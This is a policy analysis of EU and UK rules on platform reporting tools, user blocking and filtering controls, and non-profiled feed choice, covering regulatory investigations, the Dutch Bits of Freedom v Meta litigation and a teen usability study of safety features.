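Many large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán supervises much of their compliance with Article 16. It began a review of reporting tools in September 2024. According to Irish Legal News' *Irish regulator probing online platforms over reporting of illegal content*, the regulator sent formal requests for information to TikTok, X, YouTube, Meta, LinkedIn, Temu, Pinterest, Shein, Etsy, Dropbox, Hostelworld and Tumblr.

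On 2 December 2025 the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened formal investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn. It is examining whether their reporting tools are easy to access and user-friendly, whether people can report suspected child sexual abuse material anonymously, and whether the design deceives people into not reporting content as illegal (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Article 16 does not require a name in reports of such material, and a form that requires one could deter someone who came across the material and fears being suspected.

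The suspected deception resembles the problem on Facebook in Germany. The regulator was concerned that people might believe they were reporting illegal content when they were reporting a breach of the company's own rules. If it can prove that, its case under Article 25 will be stronger than one based on a long form alone, because users would have misunderstood what they were doing. It would help to test this by having people use the tool and then describe what they thought they had sent.

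Coimisiún na Meán has not announced an outcome in either case. *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (Molloy, September 2026) counted them among five investigations that the regulator had opened under the DSA within a year, and reported no decisions. Like the Commission, the regulator can end a case through a binding agreement with the company.

By December 2025, the review had led several other companies to make significant changes to their reporting tools after contact with the regulator, without a penalty. The regulator was still assessing whether the changes worked.

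Two of the five investigations concern Facebook and Instagram, but they are about dark patterns in the choice of feed rather than in reporting tools. They also show that enforcement can be slow. The regulator opened them 13 months after EDRi, a digital rights network, and three other organisations complained in April 2025, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). Companies can also go to court before any decision. In proceedings covered in The Irish Times' *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026), X argued that the regulator had acted unlawfully by referring information from an investigation to its supervisory team.

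The September 2026 case against X falls under a separate Irish law, the Online Safety Code, which has more explicit rules on making features easy to find. The Code requires a video platform that allows both adult content and children under 16 to draw users' attention to its parental controls and to offer those controls when a new user signs up. The regulator suspects that X's controls are hard to find and that X doesn't mention them at sign-up. It can check whether X mentions them by opening an account, which is much simpler than proving that a form is not "user-friendly".

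### Enforcement in the UK

Ofcom's best-documented work on reporting tools has been supervision, through its audit of livestreaming services and the quarterly figures it gets from X. Neither is a finding that a company broke the law, and Ofcom's summer 2026 fines concerned other duties.

The Online Safety Act has no equivalent to Article 25's general ban on deceptive interfaces, so Ofcom would have to argue that a message about lawyers, for instance, prevents people from reporting "easily". A platform that followed the codes could reply that it had adopted every relevant measure, since the codes do not mention discouraging language.

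### Binding commitments or a fine

Supporters of commitments usually argue that they bring change sooner than a contested decision. The Commission's record on this is mixed.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Commission accepted the remedy | Months from opening to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, advertising transparency (commitments) | February 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 | 22 |
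| Meta, reporting and appeals (commitments) | April 2024 | October 2025 | November 2026 | 31 |
| X, advertising transparency and researchers' data access (fine, then action plan) | December 2023 | July 2024 | July 2026 | 31 |

The Meta case took as long to produce an agreed remedy as the X case, in which the Commission also imposed a fine. Seven months after its decision against X, the Commission announced that it had accepted the company's action plan (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Three cases on different subjects can't show which method is faster, but they give little support to the idea that commitments are always quick. By Meta's deadline, the DSA will have applied to Facebook and Instagram for more than three and a half years.

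The stronger advantage of commitments is their detail. Anyone with an account can check terms like "two clicks" and "three files", but not "user-friendly". TikTok's commitments were similarly concrete. They included showing the full content of each advertisement and the web addresses it links to, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency*. A Commission spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the DSA aimed for a "change in design and behaviour", and that platforms under investigation on other matters had not offered strong enough commitments.

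The main drawback is that the Commission made no final finding that Meta broke the law. Another platform with a 15-click form can still argue that its form is legal, and no court will rule on whether Meta's lawyer message was a dark pattern. Users can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the DSA, but anyone who claimed over the old form would have to prove the breach without a Commission decision to rely on. The Commission also considers repeated breaches when it sets a fine, and it has no established breach from this case to count against Meta.

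BEUC (2025), the European consumer organisation, argued when the preliminary findings came out that only deterrent enforcement would make platforms protect consumers. Whether a fine would have deterred Meta is uncertain. Kitson puts the maximum fine at more than €12 billion, which implies a turnover of about €200 billion. A €200 million fine, like Temu's, would be about 0.1% of that turnover, and a company might accept it as a cost of doing business. However, a formal finding would also have forced Meta to change the form.

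The commitments will probably help someone who needs to report a threat next spring more than a fine of that size would, provided that Meta keeps them. If it doesn't, the Commission can reopen the case and fine it for breaking them. The terms that The Brussels Times lists cover only the tools' design and set no target for how many people complete a report, so the Commission will need to look at completed reports as well as clicks.

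## UK duties to offer blocking, muting, comment controls and content filters

Blocking, muting and filtering let the councillor act without waiting for a platform to decide on her report. Ofcom's illegal content code already recommends that large services offer blocking, muting and comment controls where there is a risk of certain crimes. The Online Safety Act will also require Category 1 services to give adults more control over some kinds of harmful content, much of it legal, but that duty has not yet taken effect.

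### Blocking and comment controls in the illegal content code

Measure J1 of the code covers blocking and muting, and measure J2 covers turning off comments. Both measures apply to large services that have the relevant functions and have identified a risk of certain illegal harms.

Ofcom's *Illegal harms* (2025), a consultation on extending the two measures, lists the relevant harms, which include grooming, encouraging suicide, hate, harassment, stalking and threats. Ofcom also expects blocking and muting to reduce exposure to coercive and controlling behaviour, such as constant messages from a former partner. Measure J2 deals with abuse in the replies to a user's own posts. Ofcom's *Illegal harms further consultation* gives the examples of epilepsy trolling (posting flashing images to trigger seizures) and cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual pictures).

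Ofcom left smaller services out of J1 and J2 in December 2024, although it had proposed similar measures for some of them in its children's code. In April 2025 it proposed extending J1 and J2 to certain smaller services that children are likely to use. Under that proposal, a games chat app with 200,000 users might have to let a child block a stranger who was grooming her.

Ofcom still listed this proposal as awaiting a decision in July 2026, a year after the consultation closed. By then it had submitted two sets of amendments to the code, neither of which changed J1 or J2. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) added the check for known intimate images, and its *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) added plans for responding to a public crisis.

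A third set went to Parliament on 16 November, along with changes to three other codes, according to the UK culture department's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (DCMS, 2026). *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the responsible minister's summary of the package, does not mention blocking or comments. This omission is only weak evidence that Ofcom dropped the extension, because a short statement could easily leave out a change of scope. Either way, Parliament's 40 days to object have not run out, so J1 and J2 still apply only to large services.

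### What sections 14 to 16 of the Act require

The user empowerment duty in sections 14 to 16 protects only adults, and only on Category 1 services. Ofcom's *User Empowerment Assessment Guidance* (2026), a draft, sorts the content it covers into three categories:

- content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-harm
- content that does the same for eating disorders
- content that is abusive about race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment, or that incites hatred on those grounds.

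The hate and abuse category covers only content that attacks people for characteristics such as their sex or religion. A post that calls the councillor a corrupt idiot falls outside it, however vicious, unless it also attacks her on such grounds. The threat that names her street may fall outside it too. The platform should take the threat down under its duties on illegal content, but a filter built to this definition need not catch it.

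Section 15 requires platforms, as far as is proportionate, to offer what Ofcom calls control features for content within the three categories. When an adult turns on a feature, the platform must use systems "designed to effectively" either make the user less likely to encounter the content or alert the user to it. What is proportionate depends mainly on the platform's assessment of its own service and on the company's size and capacity.

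The word "effectively" describes the design, so a filter that misses some posts can still comply, but one that looked for only three banned words would be much harder to defend.

The platform must also make these features easy to access and give every registered adult an early chance to keep or change each default setting. It must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users.

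### Which services the duty covers, and when it starts

The eleven services in Category 1 are Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services and list of emerging Category 1 services* also lists iMessage, Messenger, Threads and Wikipedia as close to the threshold. These four have no Category 1 duties. Neither do Discord, Twitch, Mumsnet and Nextdoor, which are in Category 2B and have different duties.

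Whether a service goes on the register depends on its size and functions, not on how dangerous it is. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explains that the regulator cannot add a small service, however risky, although it can still make that service meet its duties on illegal content and protecting children. A small forum whose adult members encourage one another to starve therefore has no duty to offer them a filter. A filter might not help much there anyway, since people who join such a forum are unlikely to switch it on.

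A company can appeal against its place on the register within a month of receiving Ofcom's decision. An appeal suspends the relevant extra duties until it is resolved.

Ofcom's consultation on user empowerment closed on 2 October 2026, and it has not yet published its final decisions. In a timetable last updated in July 2026, Ofcom (2023) promises them by mid-2027 at the latest. The code must then go through Parliament, and the duties will start only when it is in force, according to Slaughter and May. If Ofcom publishes its decisions in mid-2027, the duties are unlikely to start before autumn 2027, about four years after the Act became law. Under the same timetable, Category 1 services had to give Ofcom up-to-date risk assessments by October 2026 and publish summaries by November, but those assessments concern illegal content and children.

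Liz Kendall, then the responsible minister, expressed "deep disappointment" at the delay in a letter to Ofcom, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). A legal challenge to the thresholds by the foundation behind Wikipedia was partly responsible. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it also has to consult, gather robust evidence and take account of human rights law. The lawyer Graham Smith, who quotes this statement in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), considers the slow pace predictable because the Act required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents.

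### The four-step assessment

Before choosing its tools, each Category 1 service must assess how likely adults are to encounter each category of content. Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026), a guide to the consultation, sets out four steps:

1. Establish what content to assess, using Ofcom's guidance on what does and does not count.
2. Judge how likely adults are to encounter each category and rate the likelihood as negligible, low, medium or high. The platform should consider how much of the content it has, how people use the service, which features increase the risk and how well its existing controls work.
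3. Use the ratings to find the measures in the code that apply, and record the results.
4. Report on the measures, review the assessment and update it.

Section 14 lists seven matters that the assessment must cover, including the platform's algorithms, its business model and how fast content can spread. The platform must also consider whether people with a certain characteristic, or members of a certain group, are more likely to encounter content that particularly affects them. An average across all users can hide a serious problem for such people. For example, most adults on a photo app might never see a post that promotes starvation, while the recommender system shows several a day to a woman recovering from anorexia.

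A platform will have to finish its first assessment within three months of Ofcom publishing the final guidance. Ofcom proposes a review at least every 12 months, and the Act requires a new assessment before any significant change to the service. The platform must send Ofcom the full record and publish a summary.

In the assessment, the platform has to consider how its existing controls affect people's exposure, but none of the seven matters is expressly about whether users know of the tools or can find them. A platform could show that its filter hides 95% of the relevant posts for people who turn it on, without considering that hardly anyone has turned it on.

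Counting existing controls also creates a possible loophole. If a platform rates the likelihood as negligible because its voluntary filter works well, most of the measures in the draft code no longer apply, including the one that recommends a filter. If removing the filter counted as a significant change, the platform would first have to carry out a new assessment, which should produce a higher rating. Ofcom could avoid the problem by telling platforms to rate the likelihood for a user who has switched off every optional control.

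### The eight measures in the draft code

The draft code contains eight user empowerment measures, numbered A1 to A8. The safe harbour in Ofcom's other codes will apply to this one too.

Like the Act, A1 requires platforms to make control features easy to access and to offer registered users the choice to keep or change each default setting "at the earliest possible opportunity". Ofcom interprets this as the moment a user first encounters the feature, and the platform must keep offering the choice until the user makes one.

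That interpretation is debatable. If "encounter" means opening the page where the setting is, a user who never looks through the settings will never get the choice. A prompt at sign-up or at the next login would fit "earliest possible" much better, and Ofcom has trialled versions of such a prompt. Under A1, the platform also chooses the default and can keep every filter off until the user decides.

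A2 recommends that platforms have systems to identify posts in any of the three categories. Users will not see these systems, but the filters and warnings depend on them, because a platform can hide or label only the posts it has identified.

A3 lets adults choose not to encounter one or more of the categories. The platform might, for example, keep posts in those categories out of their feeds. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could filter out eating disorder content and still see heated arguments about religion.

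Under A4, users can instead choose a warning, such as a blurred post with a label, and decide each time whether to look. The Act requires features that either reduce exposure or alert the user, and the draft code recommends both. Ofcom leaves the technical design of A3 and A4 to the platform.

A5 lets adults report content they suspect falls into one of the categories, even if it is legal, such as a post praising extreme fasting.

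A6 covers blocking and muting individual accounts, and blocking every account the user is not connected to, which Ofcom calls global blocking. A7 lets users turn off comments on their own posts. Ofcom included these two measures because platforms' systems fail to identify some of the relevant content. Neither depends on A2, since a user can block an account without anyone classifying its posts. They may therefore be the most practical measures on WhatsApp, which cannot normally read its users' messages.

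A8 is the filter for unverified users. When a user turns it on, people who have not verified their identity cannot interact with that user's posts, and the user becomes less likely to see theirs. Platforms choose which parts of the service the filter covers, and should aim to apply it where it would benefit users, particularly their safety, without materially interfering with the service's core offering. On a discussion site, for instance, hiding every comment by an unverified person could make most conversations unreadable.

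The meaning of "verified" will vary, because Ofcom does not specify which attributes a platform must check. Under the principles in its draft guidance, the check should be relevant to its purpose, reliable, open to all adults and clear to users. A badge that anyone could buy without a check would fail the reliability principle. A platform could reliably confirm that an account belongs to a real adult without learning their name. This would reduce the number of fake accounts but might not help the police find the man who threatened the councillor.

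The measures do not apply to every Category 1 service:

| Measures | Which Category 1 services |
|---|---|
| A1 (access and defaults) | Those that offer control features |
| A2 to A5 (identifying, filtering, warning, reporting) | Those where adults have a more than negligible likelihood of encountering relevant content, unless the terms of service prohibit all of it |
| A6 and A7 (blocking, muting, comments) | Those with a more than negligible likelihood, even if the terms prohibit all of it |
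| A8 (unverified users) | All |

The draft code's exception for platforms that prohibit all relevant content could leave users without a filter when the ban is poorly enforced. A platform that enforces its ban has less need of a filter, but if it prohibits hate and misses a third of it, users would have to block the accounts posting it one at a time or cut off all strangers. A better rule would make the exception depend on how much prohibited content remains on the service. Ofcom could also act under the Act's requirement that Category 1 services enforce their terms consistently.

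### Blocking a person, hiding a post and filtering a category

The tools in the two codes apply mainly to people and categories of content. Many platforms also let users hide a single post, although none of the eight measures specifically recommends offering this option.

| Tool | When it suits the problem | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a person | One known account keeps sending abuse | The person opens another account, or other people join in |
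| Hiding a post | One upsetting post keeps reappearing | The user has already seen it, and copies still get through |
| Filtering a category | Many strangers post the same kind of material | The software misses some of it and hides innocent posts |

Blocking is precise because the user chooses the account, and the platform does not have to judge what anyone wrote. But blocking accounts one at a time works poorly when abuse comes from a crowd. If 300 strangers insult the councillor after a local newspaper story, blocking them at two taps each takes 600 taps, and she has to see each insult before she knows whom to block. Global blocking takes one setting and also works against new accounts opened by people she has blocked. However, it would cut her off from any resident she isn't already connected to, which is a serious drawback for someone whose job is to hear from the public.

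The filter for unverified users also acts on people, but as a group. It works best if most ordinary users verify their identity. If only one in ten did, it could shut out nine in ten accounts, including those of whistleblowers and abuse survivors who have good reasons not to tell a platform who they are.

A category filter can keep users from seeing the content at all, but it has to classify every post. Suppose an adult's feed draws on 10,000 posts, of which 100 promote eating disorders. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly hides 2% of the rest would hide 90 harmful posts and 198 harmless ones (0.02 × 9,900). More than two-thirds of the hidden posts would be harmless, and ten harmful posts would still get through. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the harmful material is rare. The harmless posts hidden would probably be those that most resemble the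 harmful ones, such as recovery diaries and appeals for help.

The company can adjust the filter to hide fewer harmless posts, but it will then usually miss more harmful ones. Mistakes do less damage when the filter blurs a post behind a warning, because a user can still click through to a recovery diary that was blurred by mistake. If the filter removes the diary from the feed, the user will never know about it.

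### Over-removal and the burden on the target

Smith lists "baked-in over-removal of user content" among critics' complaints about the Act as a whole. For the user empowerment measures, Ofcom's main answer is that nobody has to use the tools that platforms must offer. A post that one adult filters out stays visible to everyone else.

That is a good answer for readers but a weaker one for writers. A woman who writes about her recovery from anorexia loses part of her audience if the software misclassifies her posts, and she may never find out. The answer is weaker still if a platform turns its filters on by default, because many people who stop seeing her posts would not have chosen to filter them out.

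Platforms also have to assess how their safety measures affect free expression and privacy, and publish the results. This duty has applied since Ofcom published the register in July 2026. The assessments could reveal systematic errors if platforms measure how often their filters hide lawful posts by mistake.

The exception for platforms that ban all relevant content may threaten lawful speech more than the filters do, because a ban removes a post for everyone, while a filter hides it only from adults who chose the filter. Building a system that sorts posts into three categories costs money, and a company can avoid A2 to A5 by prohibiting all three. A code meant to give adults more choice should not make a ban the cheaper option, though few companies may change their rules for this reason alone, since they have other reasons to keep legal content up, including the traffic it brings.

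Another objection is that these tools leave the target to deal with the abuse. The councillor has to find the settings, read enough of the insults to know whom to block, and start again when new accounts appear. If she turns off comments, she also loses messages of support. The tools don't penalise the people who insulted her, and others can still read what they wrote about her.

In Ofcom's codes, blocking and filtering supplement the platform's duty to deal with illegal content, and Ofcom presents A6 and A7 as a backup for what moderation misses. The amendments laid in November 2026 would place more of the burden on abusers. Murray describes a recommendation that platforms have effective policies for sanctioning users who share illegal content or content harmful to children.

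This answer works best against the man who threatened the councillor, because the platform should remove his post and may suspend his account whether or not she blocks him. It does much less about the 300 people who insulted her lawfully. Unless their posts are harmful to children or break the platform's own rules, the codes give her ways to avoid seeing the insults but do not require the platform to stop people posting them.

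## Duties to give users a choice over how their feed is ranked

A recommender system may show the councillor some of the strangers' insults only because it predicted that she would react to them. A chronological feed of posts only from accounts she follows would leave out most of those insults, although she would still get the replies under her own posts. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer people in the EU a feed that is not based on profiling, but the UK's Online Safety Act has no such rule.

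### Article 27: explaining the ranking and letting users change it

Article 27 of the DSA applies to online platforms that use recommender systems, except those run by small companies. Covered platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which factors count most in deciding what users see and why some count more than others. A video app might have to explain that it relies mainly on how long people watch similar videos. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing those factors.

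If a platform offers more than one way of ranking content, users must be able to choose between them and change their choice at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens. A switch for the home feed therefore belongs on the home feed, and putting it deep in the account settings is unlikely to be enough.

This part of Article 27 does not require a platform to create a second ranking option, so a hobby forum that ranks every thread in one way can keep doing so.

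### Article 38: an option without profiling

Article 38 applies only to very large online platforms and search engines. For every recommender system they use, they must give people an alternative that does not rely on profiling. The DSA uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

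The duty applies to each recommender system, so a platform with a chronological home feed must still offer a version of its short-video feed that isn't based on profiling. A search box doesn't count as the alternative, according to *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), a note on the leading case by the law firm DLA Piper. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, argues that the duty extends to advertisements because recommender systems also select those. On that reading, users of the largest platforms must be able to turn off advertising based on profiling.

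A feed can avoid profiling without being chronological. When the duty began in August 2023, TikTok offered EU users a setting that replaced personalised videos with ones popular in their area and around the world. A chronological list of posts from followed accounts should also qualify, because it uses the accounts the user chose and predicts nothing about the user. Moving the accounts the user clicks on most to the top would probably count as profiling.

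Article 38 does not specify how long a user's choice must last, which feed new users should start with, or how good the alternative feed must be. A platform might therefore bring the profiled feed back whenever the user reopens the app, and it can make that feed the default for new users. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of the duty to offer an accessible control by July 2026. The most detailed answers so far come from a Dutch court.

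### How Facebook and Instagram handled the choice

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta on 8 September 2025 in summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can make provisional orders. The Netherlands was to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October, and the group argued that Meta's feeds shaped what millions of voters read.

Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from its claim, reports about 9.9 million Dutch users for Facebook and 8.2 million for Instagram. Both services had offered a chronological feed since March 2022, but the profiled feed was the default and the chronological one was often hard to find.

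| Part of the service | What users found, according to the claim | Did the court order easier access? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home page, Android app | Only the Instagram logo, with no sign of other feeds | Yes |
| Instagram home page, iPhone app | A small "v" beside "For you" | No |
| Facebook home page | The option was in a separate settings menu | Yes |
| Reels (short videos), both services | An automatic return to the profiled version | Yes |
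| Comments | A choice within each comments section | No |

When users who had found the chronological feed closed and reopened the app, the profiled feed came back. They also had to return to the profiled feed to use functions such as direct messages. If they sorted the comments under one post by time, the next post's comments appeared in profiled order again. A prominent arrow on the chronological feed led back to the profiled one.

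Suppose a user opens Instagram ten times a day, and each time the app resets her feed and she needs two taps to switch it back. She would make 7,300 taps a year to keep a setting she had already chosen. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting the clicks for a single change would miss most of the effort. A reporting form is different because a user completes it once, even if it takes 15 clicks.

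### The October 2025 ruling

The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that selecting a non-profiled feed is a deliberate step, and that moving to another part of the app does not show a wish to undo it. Meta therefore could not treat ordinary navigation as a new choice. The court found it plausible that having to choose "again and again" causes choice fatigue, in which people give up on a preference because they are tired of repeating it.

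The court found breaches of Articles 27 and 38. It also held that the resets were a dark pattern under Article 25. That part of the ruling may be easier to challenge because Article 25 exempts practices covered by the GDPR, which regulates profiling. The orders could still rest on Article 27, since the right to select a preferred option means little if the platform resets the selection.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) restates the two orders. Within two weeks, Meta had to:

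1. keep a user's choice of feed when they move to another section or reopen the app or website
2. make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page and in Reels on both services.

Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) describes the second item as a recommendation, but the appeal judgment makes clear that both were orders. The orders apply only to users in the Netherlands.

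Bits of Freedom had also complained that the chronological feed lacked important functions, but the court made no order on this because the group had not asked for one. Under the court's orders, the profiled feed remains the default for users who have not chosen another.

### How long the change took

Bits of Freedom thought Meta could make the changes in two weeks, since X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and the exercise app Strava already had lasting settings, and Instagram's own website gave direct access to options not based on profiling. Meta told the District Court that it needed at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should end with the elections.

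Fabbri takes these two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. That goes further than the evidence, because companies often make alternative arguments that do not fit together well. But if the court had accepted both, Dutch users would have got nothing from the order, which would have expired months before Meta finished the work.

Meta then asked the appeal court to suspend the orders until 31 January 2026. It said the changes affected the core of both services, needed privacy, security and other tests, and had to go through Apple's and Google's approval procedures. In *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), issued the day before the elections, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal allowed a suspension until 31 December. It considered that a temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. The elections therefore took place with the old design still in use, although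 the case had been urgent because of its effect on voters' access to information.

Most Dutch users got the new version on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, so both estimates were wrong. Meta kept about 4% of users on the old version until at least mid-March, citing bugs and other technical problems. That is nearly 400,000 people on Facebook and about 330,000 on Instagram, based on Bits of Freedom's user figures, and some people are counted in both.

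Even so, the case moved quickly by the standards of DSA enforcement. Dutch users got a new design 120 days after Bits of Freedom served its claim, compared with 31 months for the Commission's case on Meta's reporting tools.

### The appeal

One working day before the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). Meta told the court that it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings, so the group was too optimistic in concluding that the changes could be treated as permanent.

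On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld both orders against Meta. It rejected Meta's argument that the matter was no longer urgent once the elections were over, holding that a claim to stop a continuing breach of users' rights is urgent by its nature. The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million; Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days.

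Bits of Freedom argued that many people would not realise that the "v" beside "For you" opened a menu with another feed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the argument, finding it sufficiently plausible that users would recognise a common symbol for a dropdown menu. After the first ruling, DLA Piper had advised platforms to label the control plainly and avoid "detours into menus, logos or gestures". Since the appeal, that advice looks stricter than what the Dutch courts require.

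The judges did not rely on any test with users in their reasoning, and may not have had one. They considered what a "v" commonly means, but not how many people notice it and guess that it leads to a chronological feed, which task studies can measure directly.

Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. The case was still pending in late August 2026, and Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta appeared to comply with all the orders. The two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Compliance had been difficult to check because Meta introduced the changes in phases and often showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen.

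### Outside the Netherlands

The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning could apply across the EU. Answering questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government said the court had interpreted existing EU rules and had not created a stricter national standard. The EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what those rules mean.

Meta's main objection to the Dutch case was that the Commission and national regulators, rather than courts, should decide such matters. This is a weak legal argument because the DSA allows private claims, but it has some force as a practical concern, since courts in several countries could order different designs for the same button. For now, Meta has to give users in the Netherlands a lasting choice that it does not have to give users in Belgium.

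Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could extend the change to the rest of the EU through its two investigations into Facebook and Instagram. Bits of Freedom was one of the groups whose complaint prompted them. According to the regulator's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, they will examine whether users can readily select and change their feed, as Article 27 requires, and whether the design manipulates them away from the non-profiled option. Meta denies any breach and says it announced a non-profiling option in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*. That does not answer the allegation, which is about whether users can reach the option and keep it.

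In July 2026 Meta asked a court to halt both investigations (The Irish Times, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026). The European Commission's announcement of Meta's November 2026 commitments does not mention the choice of feed.

Yearly audits also check the largest platforms, but an auditor who tests the setting in a single session may miss the problem that decided the Dutch case, which was that the profiled feed returned the next morning. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of compliance with the DSA, describes how the accountancy firm EY tested compliance with Article 27. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Meta, it inspected the service and concluded that the control was available and "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's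 home page and Reels.

### How many people choose a non-profiled feed

The Dutch judgments contain no figures on how many people use the chronological feed, and the Commission seems to have lacked good figures too. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a recommender system that doesn't profile them. Nearly a year later, Fabbri still considered it an open question whether people would use the extra control if they had it.

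Figures from before the Dutch change would be hard to interpret anyway. If 10% of users preferred the chronological feed but most of them tired of selecting it, a count of users on a given day might show 1%, and Meta could present that as proof of low demand. To tell whether people didn't want the feed or had tired of selecting it, a researcher would need to know how many ever selected it, how many of them still had it a month later, and how many had switched back themselves.

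Meta should be able to produce these numbers, since it routinely compares versions of its screens and has run one design in the Netherlands and another in neighbouring countries since January 2026. Comparing Dutch and Belgian users before and after the change would give a better idea of demand than a single EU-wide percentage. The comparison would be imperfect, partly because news coverage of the case may have prompted Dutch users to look for the setting.

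### The UK's narrower rules

In the UK, Ofcom's children's code recommends that certain large services give children a way to say they dislike something the recommender system has shown them. A 14-year-old who keeps seeing videos about extreme dieting could press a button to ask for fewer of them.

This differs from the right in Article 38 because the button gives the recommender system more information about the child, and the platform continues to profile her. That may suit a child who likes her feed except for one subject, such as dieting. A non-profiled feed of popular videos could even show her more about dieting than a well-adjusted personal one. But she has to see a harmful video before she can object to it, and she depends on the system to recognise similar ones. Experiments are needed to establish whether such buttons work.

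Adults in the UK have no general right to a non-profiled feed. None of the eight measures in Ofcom's draft code for Category 1 services involves offering a different method of ranking. UK data protection law lets people object to some kinds of profiling, but it does not require platforms to offer them another feed. If Instagram removed its chronological feed in the UK, the councillor could not insist on seeing her residents' posts in the order they wrote them. Once the new duties are in force, she could still filter out posts that abuse people for their religion.

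## Whether people know of safety features and can find them

Before the councillor can report a threat or filter out abuse, she has to know, or at least suspect, that the tool exists, and then find it. Researchers test awareness by asking people whether they have come across a tool, and findability by asking them to find it. People in a findability test learn from the task that the tool exists, so the test can't measure how many already knew.

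People may be unable to find a feature they know about, or able to find one they didn't know existed. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a 16-year-old to set a screen-time limit on YouTube. After 17 clicks the teenager still hadn't found the control, and the researcher ended the attempt. When asked to do the same on Instagram, the teenager said, "I thought that was only for YouTube", and then set a limit in ten clicks. Another 16-year-old reached Snapchat's tool for downloading personal data in three clicks and said, "I didn't even know this was a thing".

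### Six tasks on four apps

In November 2025, Dong and colleagues at Indiana University studied six tasks on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube: setting a screen-time limit, making an account private, managing notifications within the app, reporting content, downloading account data and deleting an account. They did not test every task on every app.

Two of the researchers first recorded the shortest route to each control from the app's home screen. This expert route represents the effort needed by someone who already knows where to go. Then 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 tried the tasks on two apps they used regularly. They worked on their own phones with research accounts, shared their screens over Zoom and said aloud what they were looking for. The researcher gave a hint only if a teenager asked for one or could not continue.

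The team coded 88 attempts from the recordings. It counted going back to a previous screen as a click, but not typing or scrolling. The table gives the results for reporting and for screen-time limits.

| Task | App | Clicks on expert route | Teenagers' average clicks | Range | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report content | TikTok | 6 | 7.2 | 4–11 | 4 of 6 |
| Report content | Instagram | 5 | 6.1 | 3–11 | 5 of 7 |
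| Report content | Snapchat | 5 | 11.3 | 5–24 | 2 of 3 |
| Report content | YouTube | 4 | 9.5 | 4–15 | 3 of 4 |
| Set a screen-time limit | TikTok | 8 | 12.1 | 4–22 | 6 of 7 |
| Set a screen-time limit | Instagram | 5 | 8.0 | 4–14 | 6 of 6 |
| Set a screen-time limit | YouTube | 4 | 13.0 | 6–21 | 2 of 4 |

Across all six tasks, 73 of the teenagers' 88 attempts succeeded without help, 13 succeeded with help, and two failed. All 12 attempts to make an account private succeeded without help. Reporting was harder, with 14 of 20 attempts succeeding without help.

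That 70% is only a rough guide. Just 11 teenagers made the 20 attempts, so the attempts weren't independent. Even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

### Why some reports took so many clicks

When reporting content, the teenagers struggled mostly to find the report option. They had not found it in any of the five attempts that needed help. One searched TikTok's settings without realising that a long press on the video would open the right menu. On YouTube, the same teenager started in the feedback form and took almost 11 minutes to report a video. Another looked through Snapchat's friends list instead of going to the content. A third opened the correct menu on TikTok but overlooked the report option.

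Only one attempt failed completely, on Instagram, where the menu the teenager opened had no report option. Teenagers who reached the form generally found it easier to choose a reason and confirm, although YouTube also asked one of them for a timestamp and a written description.

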